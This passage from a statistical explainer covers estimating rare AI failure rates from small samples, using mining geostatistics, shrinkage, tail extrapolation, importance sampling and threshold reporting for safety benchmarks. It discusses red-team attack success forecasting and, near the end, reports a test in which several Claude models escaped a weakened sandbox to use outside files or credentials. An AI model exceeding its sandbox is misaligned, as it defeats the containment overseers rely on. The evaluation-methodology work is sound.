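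**Uniform conditioning** applies the discrete Gaussian model separately to each panel, a large volume that contains many blocks. A panel's grade is easier to estimate than a single block's. The geologist kriges it and then predicts the mix of block grades that a panel with that estimate should contain. If *y*₀ is the normal score of the cut-off, *y*ₚ the score of the panel estimate and ρ the correlation between the scores of panel estimates and blocks, then

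share of the panel's blocks above the cut-off = 1 − Φ[(*y*₀ − ρ*y*ₚ)/√(1 − ρ²)].

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the cut-off has a score of 1, so 16 per cent of the blocks in the deposit are ore. A panel with a mid-range estimate, a score of 0, should still have about 5 per cent of its blocks above the cut-off. A panel with a score of 1 should have 37 per cent. Counting whole panels as ore or waste would miss the rich blocks in the first panel and include the poor ones in the second.

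### How far the corrections can be trusted

Zagayevskiy and Deutsch applied three of these methods to one set of gold grades at several values of *f*. With *f* at 0.4, meaning that averaging removes 60 per cent of the variance, the methods predicted the following block grades:

| Distribution | Lowest grade | Median | Highest grade | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original samples | 0.00 | 1.22 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
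| Affine correction | 0.49 | 1.27 | 3.31 | 0.58 |
| Indirect lognormal correction | 0.36 | 1.43 | 2.99 | 0.21 |
| Discrete Gaussian model | 0.06 | 1.24 | 3.45 | 0.49 |

All three corrected distributions have the same mean and variance, but their tails differ. At a cut-off of 0.4, the affine correction would class every block as ore, while the other two would not. At a cut-off of 3, the indirect lognormal correction would class none as ore. The exercise can't show which method is closest to the truth because it doesn't compare them with measured block grades. Zagayevskiy and Deutsch advise using the affine correction only when *f* is above 0.7 and the indirect lognormal correction down to about 0.5. They think all three methods work best above 0.5.

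A test at the Enterprise gold mine in Australia's Northern Territory went beyond that range. Vann and Sans (1995), in *Global Resource Estimation and Change of Support at the Enterprise Gold Mine*, used the discrete Gaussian model to go from 5-metre blast-hole samples to blocks of 3 by 8 by 5 metres. The variance fell by about 60 per cent, close to what Krige's rule predicted, and the model correctly predicted tonnages and grades over a wide range of cut-offs. This was a hard test because the sample grades were highly skewed and the reduction in variance was large. But the test covered only one zone of one mine, and Vann and Sans say the result depends on a representative set of grades and a representative semi-variogram.

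*Change Of Support For Recoverable Resource Estimation* (1999) reports that corrections derived from detailed simulations of a deposit often differ notably from those from the standard formulas.

### Shrinking failure rates

The affine formula uses only a mean and two variances, so a tester can apply it to failure rates by replacing the block variance with the variance of the true rates and the sample variance with the variance of the observed rates. However, the extra spread in the observed rates comes from noise, not from a smaller support. Averaging ore into blocks tends to make the grades more symmetrical, but removing noise does not necessarily do the same for failure rates. Starting from a distribution that suits failure rates, such as the beta distribution, is therefore safer.

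To fit one, the tester first estimates the noise. For a prompt with an observed rate *q* in *n* outputs, *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance. Averaging this over all prompts and subtracting it from the variance of the observed rates leaves an estimate of the true variance, *v*. If *m* is the mean rate, then

*a* + *b* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1, and *a* = *m* × (*a* + *b*).

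In the Beta(1, 99) pool with 100 outputs per prompt, the observed rates have an expected variance of 1.96 squared percentage points, of which 0.98 is noise. Subtracting the noise leaves a variance of 0.98 for the true rates, and the formulas then give *a* = 1 and *b* = 99.

The expected true rate of a prompt with *k* failures is then

(*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*),

which for this pool is (1 + *k*)/200. Three failures in 100 imply an expected rate of 2.0 per cent, and no failures imply 0.5 per cent. Each estimate is halfway between the observed rate and the mean of 1 per cent, because half the observed variance is noise. This is Krige's correction with a slope of 0.5.

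Results for other prompts should change the estimate for this one. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, explain why with coins. Suppose you toss a large number of coins twice each, and about a quarter land heads both times, a quarter tails both times and half one of each. Almost all the coins must be close to fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. A coin that landed heads twice is therefore probably fair too, even though its observed rate is 100 per cent.

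Statisticians call this arrangement a hierarchical model. Each unit has its own rate, the rates come from a shared distribution, and the data determine both. Several recent AI evaluations use one:

- *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts test questions into domains and subdomains. The success rates of the subdomains within a domain follow a beta distribution, so a subdomain with few trials moves towards the mean of its own domain and not towards the mean of the whole test.
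- *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by their position in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together.
- Pilditch uses a hierarchical model in the tool that stops tests early. Stopping leaves some prompts with many more outputs than others, and sharing information between prompts gives steadier overall estimates in that situation.

### Why shrunken rates give the wrong count

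Shrinkage gives the estimate with the smallest expected squared error for each prompt. But the shrunken rates, like kriged grades, vary less than the true rates, so counting how many exceed a threshold introduces a new error. The next table uses the Beta(1, 99) pool with 100 outputs per prompt.

| Rates counted | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Above 0.4% (%) | Above 2.5% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
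| True | 0.99 | 67.2 | 8.2 |
| Observed | 1.40 | 50.3 | 12.5 |
| Shrunken | 0.70 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Affine-corrected | 0.99 | 50.3 | 6.2 |

At a threshold of 2.5 per cent, the shrunken rates give less than half the true share. Part of this error arises because the rule counts only prompts above the threshold, and a prompt with four failures has a shrunken rate of exactly 2.5 per cent. Counting prompts at or above the threshold would raise the share from 3.0 to 6.2 per cent, which is still too low. At a threshold of 0.4 per cent, the shrunken rates put every prompt above the threshold, because even a prompt with no failures has a shrunken rate of 0.5 per cent.

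The affine correction gets the standard deviation right. Statisticians arrived at it independently. According to *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011), Louis proposed in 1984 to choose the estimates with the smallest squared error among those whose mean and variance match the true ones. This method is now called constrained Bayes, and for this pool it gives the same estimates as the affine correction.

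The same work warns that matching only the mean and variance may give a poor approximation when the true distribution is strongly skewed. The approximation is poor here. The lowest affine-corrected rate is 0.29 per cent, for prompts with no failures, but a quarter of the prompts have true rates below that. The corrected rates also move in steps, as the observed ones do. Prompts with three failures get a corrected rate of 2.41 per cent, so lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.4 per cent raises the affine-corrected share from 6.2 to 12.5 per cent, while the true share rises only from 8.2 to 9.0 per cent.

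### Adding up probabilities

A better way to estimate the share is to treat each prompt's true rate as uncertain. Under the fitted model, the true rate of a prompt with *k* failures in 100 follows a Beta(1 + *k*, 199 − *k*) distribution, which gives the probability that the rate is above 2.5 per cent. The expected share is the average of these probabilities over all prompts, the same calculation that McLennan and Deutsch made for ore blocks.

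| Failures in 100 outputs | Share of prompts (%) | Shrunken rate (%) | Probability of a true rate above 2.5% (%) | Contribution to the share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 25.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 26.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 44.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 or more | 3.0 | 3.0 or more | 72.7 | 2.2 |

The contributions add up to 8.2 per cent, the true share. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from prompts with four failures or fewer, none of which has a shrunken rate above the threshold. Each of these prompts probably has a true rate below 2.5 per cent, but there are so many of them that a good number are above it.

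*Posterior Average Effects* (Bonhomme and Weidner, 2019) studies this estimator in economics, where researchers might want to know what share of teachers fall below some level of quality. If ρ is the fraction of the observed variance that is real, the raw estimates have 1/ρ times the true variance and the shrunken estimates have ρ times the true variance. In the Beta(1, 99) pool, ρ is one half, so the raw estimates have twice the true variance and the shrunken ones have half. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with the correct variance.

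A tester may still want a single rate for each prompt, to publish or to rank. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, showed that no set of estimates can be the best possible for individual values, for ranks and for the overall distribution all at once. They proposed a compromise. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) carries it out for the sites of a trial in these steps:

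1. Draw 5,000 possible true values for each site from its fitted distribution.
2. Pool all the draws and take as many evenly spaced quantiles as there are sites. These values form the estimated distribution.
3. Work out each site's average rank across the draws.
4. Give the lowest value to the site with the lowest average rank, the next value to the next site, and so on.

This method gives almost the same share above a threshold as summing the probabilities. It suits red-team prompts less well than trial sites, because many prompts have identical results. In a test of 1,000 prompts from the Beta(1, 99) pool, about 497 would have no failures and therefore the same expected rank. The method would still assign them different values, from almost zero to 0.69 per cent, in an arbitrary order.

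### When the assumed distribution decides the answer

Summed probabilities give the true share above the threshold on average if the statistical model is right. When there is little data, the choice of model can affect the estimate more than the results do. The next table shows three pools with a mean failure rate of 1 per cent.

| Distribution of true rates | Prompts with no failures in 100 outputs (%) | Expected rate after no failures (%) | Expected rate after three failures (%) |
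|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 78 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Beta(10, 990) | 38 | 0.91 | 1.2 |

The same clean result implies a failure rate of 0.09 per cent in one pool and ten times that in another. A tester with several hundred prompts could tell the pools apart by how many prompts never failed, but one with only a handful would have to choose a distribution with little evidence. If no prompt fails, the results give no information about how the failure rates vary.

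*The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026) describes an index equal to the weight that a typical unit's own data receive in its shrunken estimate. For the Beta(1, 99) pool, this weight is 0.09 with ten outputs per prompt, 0.5 with 100 and 0.91 with 1,000. When the weight is low, the result depends mostly on the shared distribution.

A beta distribution can also match the mean and variance exactly and still give the wrong share. Suppose 49.5 per cent of prompts never fail and the other 50.5 per cent each have a failure rate of 1.98 per cent. This pool has the same mean and variance as Beta(1, 99), but none of its prompts has a failure rate above 2.5 per cent. A tester who used the method above with 100 outputs per prompt would, on average, get Beta(1, 99), and by summing the probabilities would estimate the share above 2.5 per cent at about 8.7 per cent.

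Whether the tester could notice the mistake depends on the number of outputs per prompt and the number of prompts. With two outputs per prompt, the tester could not notice it with any number of prompts, because both pools produce the same proportions of prompts with zero, one and two failures. With 100 outputs per prompt, 56 per cent of prompts in the two-group pool would have no failures, against 50 per cent under Beta(1, 99). That difference would be obvious in 1,000 prompts, but in 24 it amounts to between one and two prompts, which is less than the ordinary variation from test to test.

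Tian and colleagues prove that this limit is general. With *t* trials per unit, the results depend only on the first *t* moments of the distribution, which are the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *pᵗ*. Two distributions that share these moments cannot be told apart, however many units are tested. They measure error as the gap between the true and estimated shares, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100 per cent. In the worst case, no method can reduce this error below 1/(4*t*), which is 5 percentage points for five trials per unit. The worst case allows rates anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so the figure does not apply directly to a pool in which every prompt rarely fails.

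Their result means that a tester doesn't have to assume a beta distribution. The error in raw rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, while their method, which matches the estimated moments, achieves 1/*t* when there are enough units. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) prove the same 1/*t* rate for the distribution that makes the observed results most likely, whatever its shape. But their guarantee requires the number of units to grow exponentially with the number of trials per unit, so it gives little assurance to a tester with eleven hazard categories.

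Summing probabilities gives some protection against a wrong model, because the sum depends on each unit's results as well as on the fitted distribution. Bonhomme and Weidner prove that no estimator in a broad class has a smaller worst-case error when the true distribution is close enough to the assumed one. When the two distributions are further apart, the worst-case error is still at most twice the smallest possible. Both results concern the error that remains with a very large number of units, and that error can still be large. When Bonhomme and Weidner estimated how the effects of growing up in different places vary across the United States, they concluded that the data were too noisy to be confident about the exact shape of the distribution.

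The triple-goal estimates have the same weakness. *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) criticizes them for being sensitive to their Bayesian assumptions.

Having few units also makes it hard to measure how much the true rates vary. Suppose a test covers eleven hazard categories, with 24 prompts each and one output per prompt. If every category has a true failure rate of 5 per cent, none is above a threshold of 10 per cent. If the true rates follow Beta(3, 57), which has the same mean, 5.7 per cent of categories are above it on average. The expected variance of the observed rates is only 38 per cent larger in the second case. With eleven categories, the observed variance typically differs from its expected value by about half that value, so one such test can't reliably show whether the true rates differ at all.

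AI evaluations often have few units. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) measures refusals on 100 harmful prompts, but its tests of agents use 15 tasks in one case and 27 questions in another. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compares novices who could use a language model with novices who had only the internet, uses a hierarchical model to share information across just five tasks. The model was chosen by cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts results left out of the fit. Cross-validation is a sensible way to decide whether sharing information helps, but it would not reveal much about the shape of a distribution from only five draws.

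Shrinkage also requires a reason to treat the units as alike. A geologist wouldn't pull the estimate for a block in a known rich zone towards the average of the whole mine. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers have not matched prompts for difficulty across hazard categories, so the categories may not be alike. One category's high failure rate may be real for its prompts, and shrinking it towards the common mean would hide that. Grouping similar categories and shrinking within each group reduces this risk but leaves even fewer units from which to estimate each distribution.

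## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated from a small sample?

Failures too rare to observe can be estimated from a small sample, but only by assuming something about the failures that the test did not see. If that assumption is false, the estimate can be wrong by orders of magnitude. Some methods extrapolate from near misses. Others sample in a way that makes failures common, then correct the estimate for that sampling.

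### Too few prompts

The corrections for noise deal with having too few outputs per prompt, but a test can also have too few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 has a 50 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, and every other prompt has a one-in-a-million chance. The rare prompts then cause about 91 per cent of all harmful answers, yet a test of 1,000 random prompts has a 98 per cent chance of including none of them. If it includes none, collecting more outputs from those 1,000 prompts would only measure the one-in-a-million rate more precisely, while the model's overall failure rate is eleven times as high.

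Similarly, if all of a mine's drill holes miss a narrow, rich vein, assaying the cores again will not reveal it.

Larger tests help only up to a point. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulated deployment loses resolution as events become rarer.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues estimate rare failures from near misses. A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability of producing one, called its elicitation probability, and a prompt at 0.1 per cent is closer to failing than one at one in a billion. They take the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts, measure how fast these rise as prompts become rarer, and extend the trend to still rarer prompts. In a plain-language summary, they compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting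 how cold it is further down.

The method first converts each elicitation probability *p* to a score that rises with *p*:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the maxima of many different distributions approach one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. If *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, the upper tail is then a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

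ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting *S* equal to 1/*n* gives the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, and converting that score back gives an elicitation probability, *Q*(*n*).

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The straight line implies that the exponent shrinks by another quarter each time prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 should therefore have a probability above 0.56 per cent, and one in 100,000 a probability above 2.1 per cent.

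Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from this line:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts. The forecast is *Q*(*n*), which is 2.1 per cent for 100,000 prompts in the example.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts above a threshold. The forecast is 1/*n* for the *n* at which *Q*(*n*) equals the threshold. In the example, one prompt in 26,000 exceeds 1 per cent, although a test of 1,000 prompts would probably contain none.
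- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* prompts produces one output, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). It can be high when no single prompt is risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the aggregate risk is 63 per cent.

The behaviour frequency is especially sensitive to the slope of the line. If the exponent in the example shrank by 20 or 30 per cent at each step, instead of 25 per cent, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts would be 1.2 or 3.4 per cent respectively, less than a threefold difference. But the forecast share of prompts above a 10 per cent threshold would be one in 84 million or one in 1.2 million, a seventyfold difference.

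### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which they could calculate without sampling outputs.

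The method's forecasts were usually fairly close but occasionally very far out. When they were extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. Across all the sizes tested, 72 per cent were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

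Jones and colleagues compared the top-ten method with a lognormal distribution fitted to −ln *p* for all the tested requests. The lognormal fit had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the worst-query risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the top-ten method. The lognormal fit depends mostly on ordinary requests, which may be a poor guide to extreme ones. A forecast that leaned neither way would be too low half the time, so at 34 per cent the top-ten method leans towards overestimating risk, which is the better direction for a safety test.

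The gap was much wider for behaviour frequency. The top-ten method missed by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the lognormal fit by 3.3 to 4.0. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 requests missed by 1.3 orders of magnitude with the top-ten method and 2.5 with the lognormal fit.

Because a model can give the same information in many wordings, not just one fixed sentence, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 outputs per request and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk missed by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest rate in the small set would remain the highest.

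This result is encouraging, but sampling noise will tend to have raised the ten highest observed rates, which is the information effect again. The test could not reveal this error because the rates in the larger set contained the same kind of noise.

### When the trend does not continue

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the top-ten method on real user prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models tested.

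The forecast assumes that the tail stays close to a straight line out to the rarity of interest, and that the tested prompts include the kinds that will turn out to be riskiest. The paper also divides the forecast error into parts.

Noise in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but on average its true rarity, measured on a logarithmic scale, is greater. The fitted scores therefore rise too fast as rarity increases. This may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only a third of the time.

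If the true scores follow a curve, the forecast will be too high when they rise more slowly than the line and too low when they rise faster.

The forecast will be too low if the test sample misses a rare kind of prompt that is likely to cause a failure. Suppose we add the rare prompts described earlier to the pool in the worked example, so that one prompt in 50,000 has a 50 per cent chance of failure. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly include none of them, and the forecast from the line will be a worst-query risk of about 2 per cent for 90,000 prompts. But a set of 90,000 has an 83 per cent chance of containing at least one of the rare prompts, and its worst-query risk is then at least 50 per cent.

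The two studies may disagree because their prompts came from different sources. Jones and colleagues generated all the requests about a substance from the same instructions, so the tested and untested requests were probably very similar. Real users' requests are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts failed even though they drew both sets of prompts from the same collection, with no change in what users asked.

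No forecasting formula can supply information about rare prompts that the common ones don't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that the line fits its riskiest prompts better. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by 14 in a grid of squares with rare traps.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

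Importance sampling makes rare failures more common in the sample, so their probability can be estimated without extrapolation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the alteration.

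Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the original model gives the answer *x*, and *R*(*x*) the probability that the altered model does. If *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate is

average of [*P*(*x*)/*R*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*) over the sampled answers.

The altered model gives each answer *x* with probability *R*(*x*), so each harmful answer contributes *R*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*R*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) to the estimate on average. The average estimate is therefore the total original probability of all the harmful answers, which is the elicitation probability.

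Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 outputs and the altered model does so half the time, with each harmful answer making up the same share of all harmful answers in both models. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 outputs from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. Its standard error is 4.5 per cent of the true value. Sampling from the original model would take about five million outputs to achieve the same precision, and 500 outputs from it would have a 95 per cent chance of showing no failures.

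Gains in practice are much smaller, because an altered model also changes the proportions and some answers get far larger weights than others. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and that 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can give every answer the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model into the altered one. But an unbiased estimate can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 0.005 per cent. The altered model gives the first kind half the time and the second kind once in a million. In a test of 500 outputs, the second kind will almost never appear, and the estimate will be about half the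 true risk. In about one test in 2,000 it will appear, with a weight of 50, and the estimate will be about 1,000 times the true risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

Such errors are hard to detect for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary outputs per prompt. Even at a failure rate of one in 1,000, that yields only about ten failures, and the 95 per cent interval for the rate is 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. They left out prompts that showed no failures in the 10,000 outputs, so the comparison provides little evidence about their smallest estimates, one of which was five in a trillion.

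The judge's false alarms also limit how small a rate the method can measure, because the weights correct for the altered model but not for the judge's errors.

Importance sampling over answers finds rare answers to a known prompt, but it does not find rare prompts. Jones and colleagues had suggested it as a cheaper way to get the elicitation probabilities their forecasts need. Angell and colleagues tried a simpler forecast on 7,725 prompts, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They used a random 30 per cent of the prompts to predict the riskiest among the rest. If *F* is the share of tested prompts with an elicitation probability at or below a threshold, the forecast chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is

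1 − *Fⁿ*.

The predictions were accurate and needed no assumption about the shape of the tail. However, *F* is 1 for any threshold above the riskiest tested prompt, so the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. The random split also put rewordings of almost every request in both groups, so the test did not show what happens when a whole kind of request is missing.

### Searching for rare inputs

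Wu and Hilton (2025) had already set out the problem for rare inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024. They ask how often a random input from a known distribution makes a model behave in a certain way, when random sampling would almost never show that behaviour. They studied a harmless behaviour, the model's choice of one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the next in a text.

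Wu and Hilton tested the methods on small models with one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random inputs, among which a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times.

One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs likely to trigger the target token and weighting the results. A second group, called activation extrapolation, used the model's internal state instead. The better method in this group split the state behind each output into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turned 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which could produce the target token even if no real sample did.

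Importance sampling gave the better estimates overall, and both approaches beat random sampling. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did the work, adds in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, that more advanced sampling methods might have done even better.

But importance sampling fails if the search finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

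Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that input searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that paired internal states tended to overestimate because the two parts were not independent. They also criticized Wu and Hilton's earlier scoring because it adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

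Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than the older one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also work in stages, but on answers. They sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure.

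### From 100 attempts to 1,000

A tester may instead want to know what would happen with more attempts on the same requests. Feng and colleagues estimate the share of requests on which an attack succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts, using only 100 attempts per request. They fit a beta distribution to the success rates while allowing for noise. When the number of attempts *N* is large, the share of requests with no success so far, *U*(*N*), is then roughly proportional to *N*⁻*ᵃ*, where *a* is the first parameter of the beta distribution. This gives

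*U*(1,000) ≈ *U*(100) × (100/1,000)*ᵃ*.

If 40 per cent of requests have had no success after 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, about 16 per cent will have had none after 1,000. The forecast success rate is therefore about 84 per cent.

The baseline in the comparison assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, so the baseline predicts that it will never succeed.

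Feng and colleagues tested both estimators on 159 requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true success rates. Their estimator had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. Its largest error was about six points. Nine of its twelve forecasts were too low, though several by less than one point.

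The simple formula also requires *N* to be much larger than *b*, the second parameter of the beta distribution. For the Beta(1, 99) pool, it gives a success rate of 95 per cent after 1,000 attempts, but the exact figure is 91 per cent. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for such cases. They describe values of *b* below 2 as common, but eight of their twelve fitted values were above 2, and the largest was 16.

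More seriously, a beta distribution implies that every request will eventually succeed. If a tenth of requests can never succeed, the true rate levels off at 90 per cent while the forecast keeps rising towards 100. After 100 attempts, a request that can never succeed usually looks the same as one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the twelve cases. In the other three, Feng and colleagues suspect that too many requests had success rates close to 0 or 100 per cent.

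### What each method assumes

Feng and colleagues' forecast depends on the requests with the lowest success rates, because these are the last to succeed, while Jones and colleagues' forecast depends on the prompts with the highest rates. The methods therefore need different parts of the distribution of success rates to be regular, and they fail in different ways.

| Method | What it tries to reach | Assumption about what is unseen | Likely error if the assumption fails |
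|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ten extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Riskier prompts than any tested | The highest scores continue along a straight line, with no new kind of prompt | Too low if a risky kind is missing; either way if the line bends |
| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | Rare answers to a known prompt | The altered model often gives every important kind of harmful answer | Usually too low, occasionally far too high |
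| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Rare inputs from a known distribution | A search can find the inputs that matter | Too low, often zero |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Rare inputs that a search may not find | Parts of the model's internal state are independent | Too high in Parulekar and Liu's tests |
| Beta extrapolation (Feng and colleagues) | More attempts on the same requests | Success rates follow a beta distribution | Too high if some requests can never succeed |

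A tester can check some of these assumptions by hiding part of the data. A tester with 100,000 prompts could forecast from 1,000 and compare the result with the other 99,000, as Jones and colleagues did. This would reveal a bend in the line, or a risky kind of prompt that occurs once in 20,000. A kind that occurs once in 10 million would probably be absent from both groups, so the forecast could pass the check and still be badly wrong for a deployment of a billion prompts.

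## How should a small-sample failure rate be reported against a threshold?

A report should give the number of trials and failures, an upper bound on the failure rate, and the rule for deciding whether the model passes. Many published results give only a percentage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79 per cent) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of tests that a model passes or fails. Benchmarks typically give that proportion as a single figure with no confidence interval.

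This does little harm when the result is far from the limit, but when it is close, the reader needs to know how easily chance could have put the result on the other side.

### How often do published limits misjudge a model?

Until June 2026, xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. As worded, the rule compares the observed proportion with this limit without allowing for sampling error. The chance that it would misjudge a model depends on the number of queries. The table shows this chance for a model whose true rate is 1 percentage point below the limit and for one whose true rate is 1 point above it.

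| Queries | Most answers allowed | Chance that a model at 4% fails (%) | Chance that a model at 6% passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 37 | 28 |
| 500 | 24 | 15 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 99 | 2 | 2 |

MLCommons gives its top grade, "Excellent", to systems with fewer than 0.1 per cent violating responses. For official tests with the 2024 version of the benchmark, it wrote 12,000 hidden prompts, about 1,000 for each of twelve hazards. On 12,000 prompts, a system can get "Excellent" with at most 11 violations. A system with a true rate of 0.08 per cent would miss the grade 26 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.12 per cent would get it 23 per cent of the time.

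The grades for single hazards are less reliable. With 1,000 prompts, one violation is exactly 0.1 per cent, so a system gets "Excellent" only if it has no violations. A system whose true violation rate is half the permitted rate would miss the grade 39 per cent of the time, while a system with twice the permitted rate would get it 14 per cent of the time.

The lower grades depend on the ratio of the tested system's failure rate to the reference system's, so sampling error in both rates affects the result. Suppose the reference has a true rate of 1 per cent for some hazard and the tested system has a true rate of 1.4 per cent, which is within the limit of 1.5 times the reference. If each system answers 1,000 prompts and their errors are independent, the tested system will appear to be over the limit 42 per cent of the time. If the reference rate were known exactly, this would happen 33 per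 cent of the time. Using the same prompts for both systems probably removes some of the extra error, because a hard set of prompts raises both rates.

Developers sometimes compare results with a threshold without publishing a number for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross its second threshold for biological risk, but asks what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed a biology task within 16 hours without the model. The 95 per cent interval for that proportion is 54 to 96 per cent. The result would be inconclusive for any cut-off in that range, and without a stated cut-off a reader cannot tell whether the exercise was large enough.

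### Four models in 1,800 scenarios

Developers also compare a new model with earlier ones, and the same sampling errors affect the comparison. Anthropic tests how often its models use files or credentials from outside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an AI agent, after deliberately weakening the sandbox so that they can get out. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test had more than 1,800 scenarios, and that Mythos 5.2 used outside material in 3.1 per cent of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1 per cent and the older Mythos 5 in 39 per cent.

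If there were 1,800 scenarios, these rates correspond to about 56, 59, 92 and 702 failures. For two independent sets of *n* trials, the standard error of the gap between the observed rates is

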